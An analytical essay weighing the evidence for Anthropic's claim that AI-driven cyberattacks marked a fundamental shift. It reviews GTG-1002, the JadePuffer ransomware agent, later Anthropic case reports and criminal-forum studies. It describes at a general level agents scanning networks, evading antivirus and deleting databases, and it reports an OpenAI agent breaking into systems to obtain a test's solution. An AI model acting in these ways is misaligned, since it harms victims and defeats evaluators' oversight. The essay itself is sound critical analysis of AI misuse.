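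China rejected the accusation. The day after the report came out, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics and called such charges groundless (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. Neither response addressed any detail of the case, so neither is much evidence of who was responsible.

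Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher, asked in CyberScoop why a state-backed Chinese group would use Claude. The security researcher known as The Grugq drily asked in The Stack why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. The question is fair because using Claude sent the operation through an American company that could watch it, while hackers can run open models on their own machines and remove the safeguards.

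Graham answered that the group wanted the best available model for coding and agentic work, and that American limits on chip exports had kept Chinese developers from matching it. The first claim is plausible, particularly because the attackers put a lot of effort into hiding their access. The second also helped Anthropic's case for keeping the export controls, which Graham made in the same testimony.

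Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He told a US senator who was alarmed by the report that the senator was being manipulated by people who wanted regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules in their own favour.

Anthropic had an interest in how politicians read the case. But the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model, so the case is an awkward argument against open ones. At the December hearing, Graham asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information and continued chip controls. He did not ask for restrictions on open models. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta released open models. Anthropic's incentives are a good reason to want more evidence from it, but they don't show that its account is false.

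### Later accounts

No one else has provided that evidence so far, and no victim or government appears to have publicly confirmed how the attacks worked or how much Claude did. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted" and "partially autonomous", a more cautious description than Anthropic's, but it was based on the company's report. Graham's testimony carries some extra weight because it was under oath, but it was still Anthropic's account.

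MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the campaign follows Anthropic's report almost step by step, but it describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is a weaker claim than "state-sponsored".

Some retellings have made the campaign sound worse than Anthropic did. Lee wrote of about 30 American targets, whereas Graham had described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop's article opened by saying Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic reported about 30 targets and only a handful of breaches.

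## Do the cases show a change in AI misuse as a whole?

Even a complete account of GTG-1002 would describe only one campaign. Anthropic's "fundamental shift" is a claim about AI misuse in general, and getting from the cases to that claim takes four premises:

1. In some cases, AI has carried out attacks or large parts of them.
2. This differs in kind from the automation attackers already had.
3. The published cases reflect a wider pattern.
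4. The practice is spreading to less skilled people.

Anthropic's reports rely on all four, though they don't set out the argument this way. One well-documented attack is enough to show that AI can carry one out. But Anthropic chose which attacks to publish, so they can't show how common such attacks are, however many it publishes.

### Attacks that AI has carried out

Anthropic is the only source on what Claude did in the extortion case and the November campaign. JadePuffer, a ransomware case that became public in July 2026, provides evidence from another company. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reported that the cloud security company Sysdig had captured the attacker's code, and called the operation the first documented case of ransomware that an AI agent ran from start to finish.

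The agent got in through an unpatched server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched that server for passwords and keys, scanned the surrounding network, and attacked a separate database server that held the victim's live data. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals, left a ransom note, and then deleted entire databases.

Clark gives several reasons to think that a model was choosing the steps. Comments in the code explained why each step was worth taking, which people seldom do in commands they will use only once. The agent also acted on ordinary text planted on the target, which a scanner would not have understood. When a login failed, it sent a corrected 15-line program 31 seconds later.

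Sysdig captured more than 600 purposeful pieces of code from a short period, with similar quick corrections throughout. A person pasting from a chatbot might manage one such fix, but it is hard to see how anyone could have kept that up by hand, so the AI was an operator here. The comments alone would show only that a model had written the code.

Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, however, and doesn't know how much of the plan came from a person. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes Clark as saying that a human chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, so the operator may have supplied the access that made the worst damage possible.

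*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face breach, which became public the same month, an OpenAI agent taking a security test broke into the systems that held the solution instead of solving the problem. No criminal was involved, so the breach is evidence of what models can do but not of how people misuse them.

### Old automation and new

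In November 2025 Anthropic attributed the new attacks to three developments. Models had become much better at coding and at following complex instructions, they could work as agents, and they could use existing security software.

Attackers automated much of their work long before these cases. Metasploit, a widely used security toolkit, includes exploits so that users don't have to write their own. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, a study of online criminal communities, argue that most cybercrime was already highly automated, relied on simple ready-made resources, or both. They also argue that a lack of coding skill was not what kept criminal businesses small.

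Happe and colleagues compare agents with Metasploit. Metasploit gave more people access to exploits, but its collection is fixed and the user picks the target. An agent can combine tools in ways its maker did not foresee, its effects are harder to predict, and it takes less skill to use. Each of these properties has precedents in older security tools, but Happe and colleagues know of no earlier tool that had all of them.

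JadePuffer is an example of the difference. When one of its attempts to delete a database failed, the agent's next command dealt with the specific obstacle that had stopped it. An ordinary script could do that only if its author had expected the problem. This ability to choose the next step based on the last result is the best reason to call agents a new kind of automation. It comes from what Anthropic calls "intelligence" and "agency", while many of the tools are old.

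Anthropic now accepts much of the objection. In its September 2026 report, it says the attacks involved stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and that none depended on a technique new to defenders. The change was in the cost of the labour. Similarly, Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 actions in their June 2026 study into existing ATT&CK categories. But ATT&CK has no category for an AI that links the steps together, so this result doesn't prove that nothing is new.

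The date of the change is harder to establish because Anthropic announced a "fundamental shift" twice in three months. The first announcement, in August 2025, was based largely on the extortion case. In the second, in November, Anthropic also said that humans had still directed that case. The shift had happened by August if it means that AI went from giving advice to running commands under human direction, but the August announcement was premature if it means that AI now carries out attacks largely on its own.

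Later statements describe a more gradual change. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues wrote that frameworks around models "will make it possible for cyberattacks to be far more autonomous". In July the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers would soon be capable of fully autonomous attacks (Assured, 2026). By September Anthropic was calling AI's role "increasingly autonomous", which fits its cases better than two sudden shifts.

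### From selected cases to a rate

Anthropic called its cases representative in March 2025 but said in September 2026 that they "aren't typical misuse". The September report still draws general trends from them. For example, it notes that AI executed or orchestrated most of the operations it describes, but this may just be a result of how Anthropic chose the cases.

The published cases cannot show what share of malicious operations using AI are agentic, because nobody knows the total number of such operations. Ten agentic attacks could be half of 20 operations or a thousandth of 10,000. Ten published cases one year and 20 the next would not prove that agentic attacks had doubled, since Anthropic might have hired more investigators or gained more users.

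The June study of 832 banned accounts, which covers March 2025 to March 2026, comes closer to giving a rate. But the accounts are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose them from all those it banned in that period for having enough detail to match their activity to ATT&CK. Agentic sessions leave fuller records, so this selection may over-represent agentic misuse.

The study scores risk from 0 to 100 by adding several components together. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. With addition, someone who builds working malware still scores points when Anthropic knows of no victim, so the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

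The share of actors who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues see the increase as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they concede that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could raise the share in two ways. Anthropic may now find dangerous actors that it would have missed a year earlier. It may also score the same behaviour differently, because the scores draw partly on its safety classifiers. If many accounts are just below the cut-off for medium risk, a small rise in scores would move a large share of them above it. Even a real rise in the share would not show that the number of attackers had grown, as Guru and colleagues also claim.

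The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median actor used AI for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Looking up accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while development of malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes are in the direction one would expect if actors were moving from using AI for preparation to using it in live attacks, but Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle".

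The actors still used AI mainly for preparation. Of the 832 actors, 560 used it to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (moving through a victim's network). Yet 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, an agentic product, so most of those who did were apparently not using it for lateral movement. Claude Code users also scored about the same as chatbot users.

The 6.5% is not the share of agentic attacks either. It can include people who only asked for advice, and it can miss an agent that steals data from a single server without moving to another. GTG-1002 stood out because it used AI to link the stages of an attack, but Guru and colleagues don't say how many of the other actors did the same, which is the number most relevant to Anthropic's claim. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but they came from Anthropic's data, so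 they are not a second measurement.

Criminals' own conversations suggest a smaller change. Hughes and colleagues used a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They picked out 97,895 discussions about AI from the three years after ChatGPT's release and closely read about 3,200 of them. They later added material up to 10 July 2026.

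They found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. AI had made more difference in businesses that already relied on automation, such as search-engine spam, social media bots and romance scams. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, but mostly for ordinary software work connected with illegal businesses. Members discussed using agents largely for dull administrative tasks.

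The 2026 part of the study is smaller. It covers 575 discussions, and a language model selected most of them. Hughes and colleagues had found that this method picks too many long conversations about AI coding. That bias would tend to exaggerate AI's role in coding, so it is unlikely to explain why they found so little change.

A more serious limit is that Hughes and colleagues studied forums anyone can join, which leaves out closed groups and state hackers such as GTG-1002. Anthropic's case studies, in turn, would not include an ordinary forum member who uses Claude to fix a website. Both accounts could be right if a few capable groups have adopted agents while most criminals have not. Hughes and colleagues argue that a widespread change would have produced a visible trade in agentic tools and advice on the forums, but they found none.

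Other AI companies' reports don't settle whether AI misuse as a whole has changed. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and concluded that attackers mainly used models to gather information, write and debug malware, and produce material for scams and phishing, but rarely used them for novel attacks. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were starting to look into AI-driven penetration testing, the practice of breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. This makes it less likely that what Anthropic saw was peculiar to Claude, but OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, choose which cases to publish.

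### Whether less skilled people can now do it

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, makes the boldest claim about skill: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It also says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of actor the company investigated. Four of its cases show the range:

| Actor | Outcome | What people did |
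|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations; stole email from at least eight and over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority | Chose targets, directed intrusions and adjusted the automated workflows |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Took more than a terabyte from a technology provider; in another breach, took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company | Set general goals and made the extortion demands |
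| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | Targeted about 50 organisations; took student data from an education company and citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency | Built the workflows, used the results and took part in intrusions |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets linked to European politics | Chose targets and gave agents their tasks |

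The cases varied in how much the AI did alone. GTG-20006 had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected, but a person still made each targeting decision. One ShinyHunters affiliate used agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. GTG-10007 had 13 agents that gathered mostly public material on a schedule, even while their owners were away.

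More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic says a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, and that people kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. None of the hacking cases involved the company's most capable models, so attackers with access to those models may be able to do more than these cases show.

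Outsiders can check more of this report than of earlier ones. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the groups, and in July 2026 Microsoft had already described the method GTG-20006 used to infect the devices of people on hotel Wi-Fi. This evidence supports Anthropic's account of the attacks, but not its claims about how much of the work the AI did.

The cases are good evidence that agentic attacks have spread beyond one state-sponsored group, but weaker evidence that the attackers lacked skill. GTG-20006 matches public descriptions of Midnight Blizzard, an established Russian espionage group. GTG-10007, which probably worked from Changsha, included two undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

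AI's effect on the criminals' skill is harder to judge. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys, but left one server's address exposed. That person may have been a careless expert, or a novice who relied on AI for the difficult parts. The hacktivist's results are impressive for one person, but Anthropic doesn't show what that person could do without AI. In both cases, the evidence that AI increased the scale of the operation is clearer than the evidence that it made the person more skilled.

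On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped people who could already program. Experienced members said users had to know enough to ask for the right thing and notice when the code was wrong. Beginners had little use for AI coding tools because they could get ready-made scripts that worked, and in 2026 many newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results. The companies' safeguards also hindered members, who reported from late 2024 that methods for getting around the safeguards often stopped working within days.

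ZeroFox, a security company, likewise reported in 2026 that it had not seen packaged agentic attack kits for sale. Agentic attacks could still have spread to beginners, because some agentic frameworks are free to download. Anthropic says that two of the groups in its September report used publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI.

JadePuffer may be the best example of an unskilled person using an agent. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the operator looked like an amateur. In Scholes (2026), *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Walton pointed out that nobody had made sure to keep the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. Walton also said the operator had not provided a Bitcoin address. The ransom note did contain one, but it is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation,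 and Clark could not tell whether the operator controlled it or the model had copied it from its training data.

Less than three weeks after Sysdig's first report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described new ransomware from the same operator, built to destroy AI models. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) identified it as ENCFORGE. ZeroFox expects the next agentic ransomware campaign to come from another unknown or little-regarded group, but it also considers agents unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work. Amateurs using agents may therefore be able to destroy a company's data well before they are able to collect a ransom for it.
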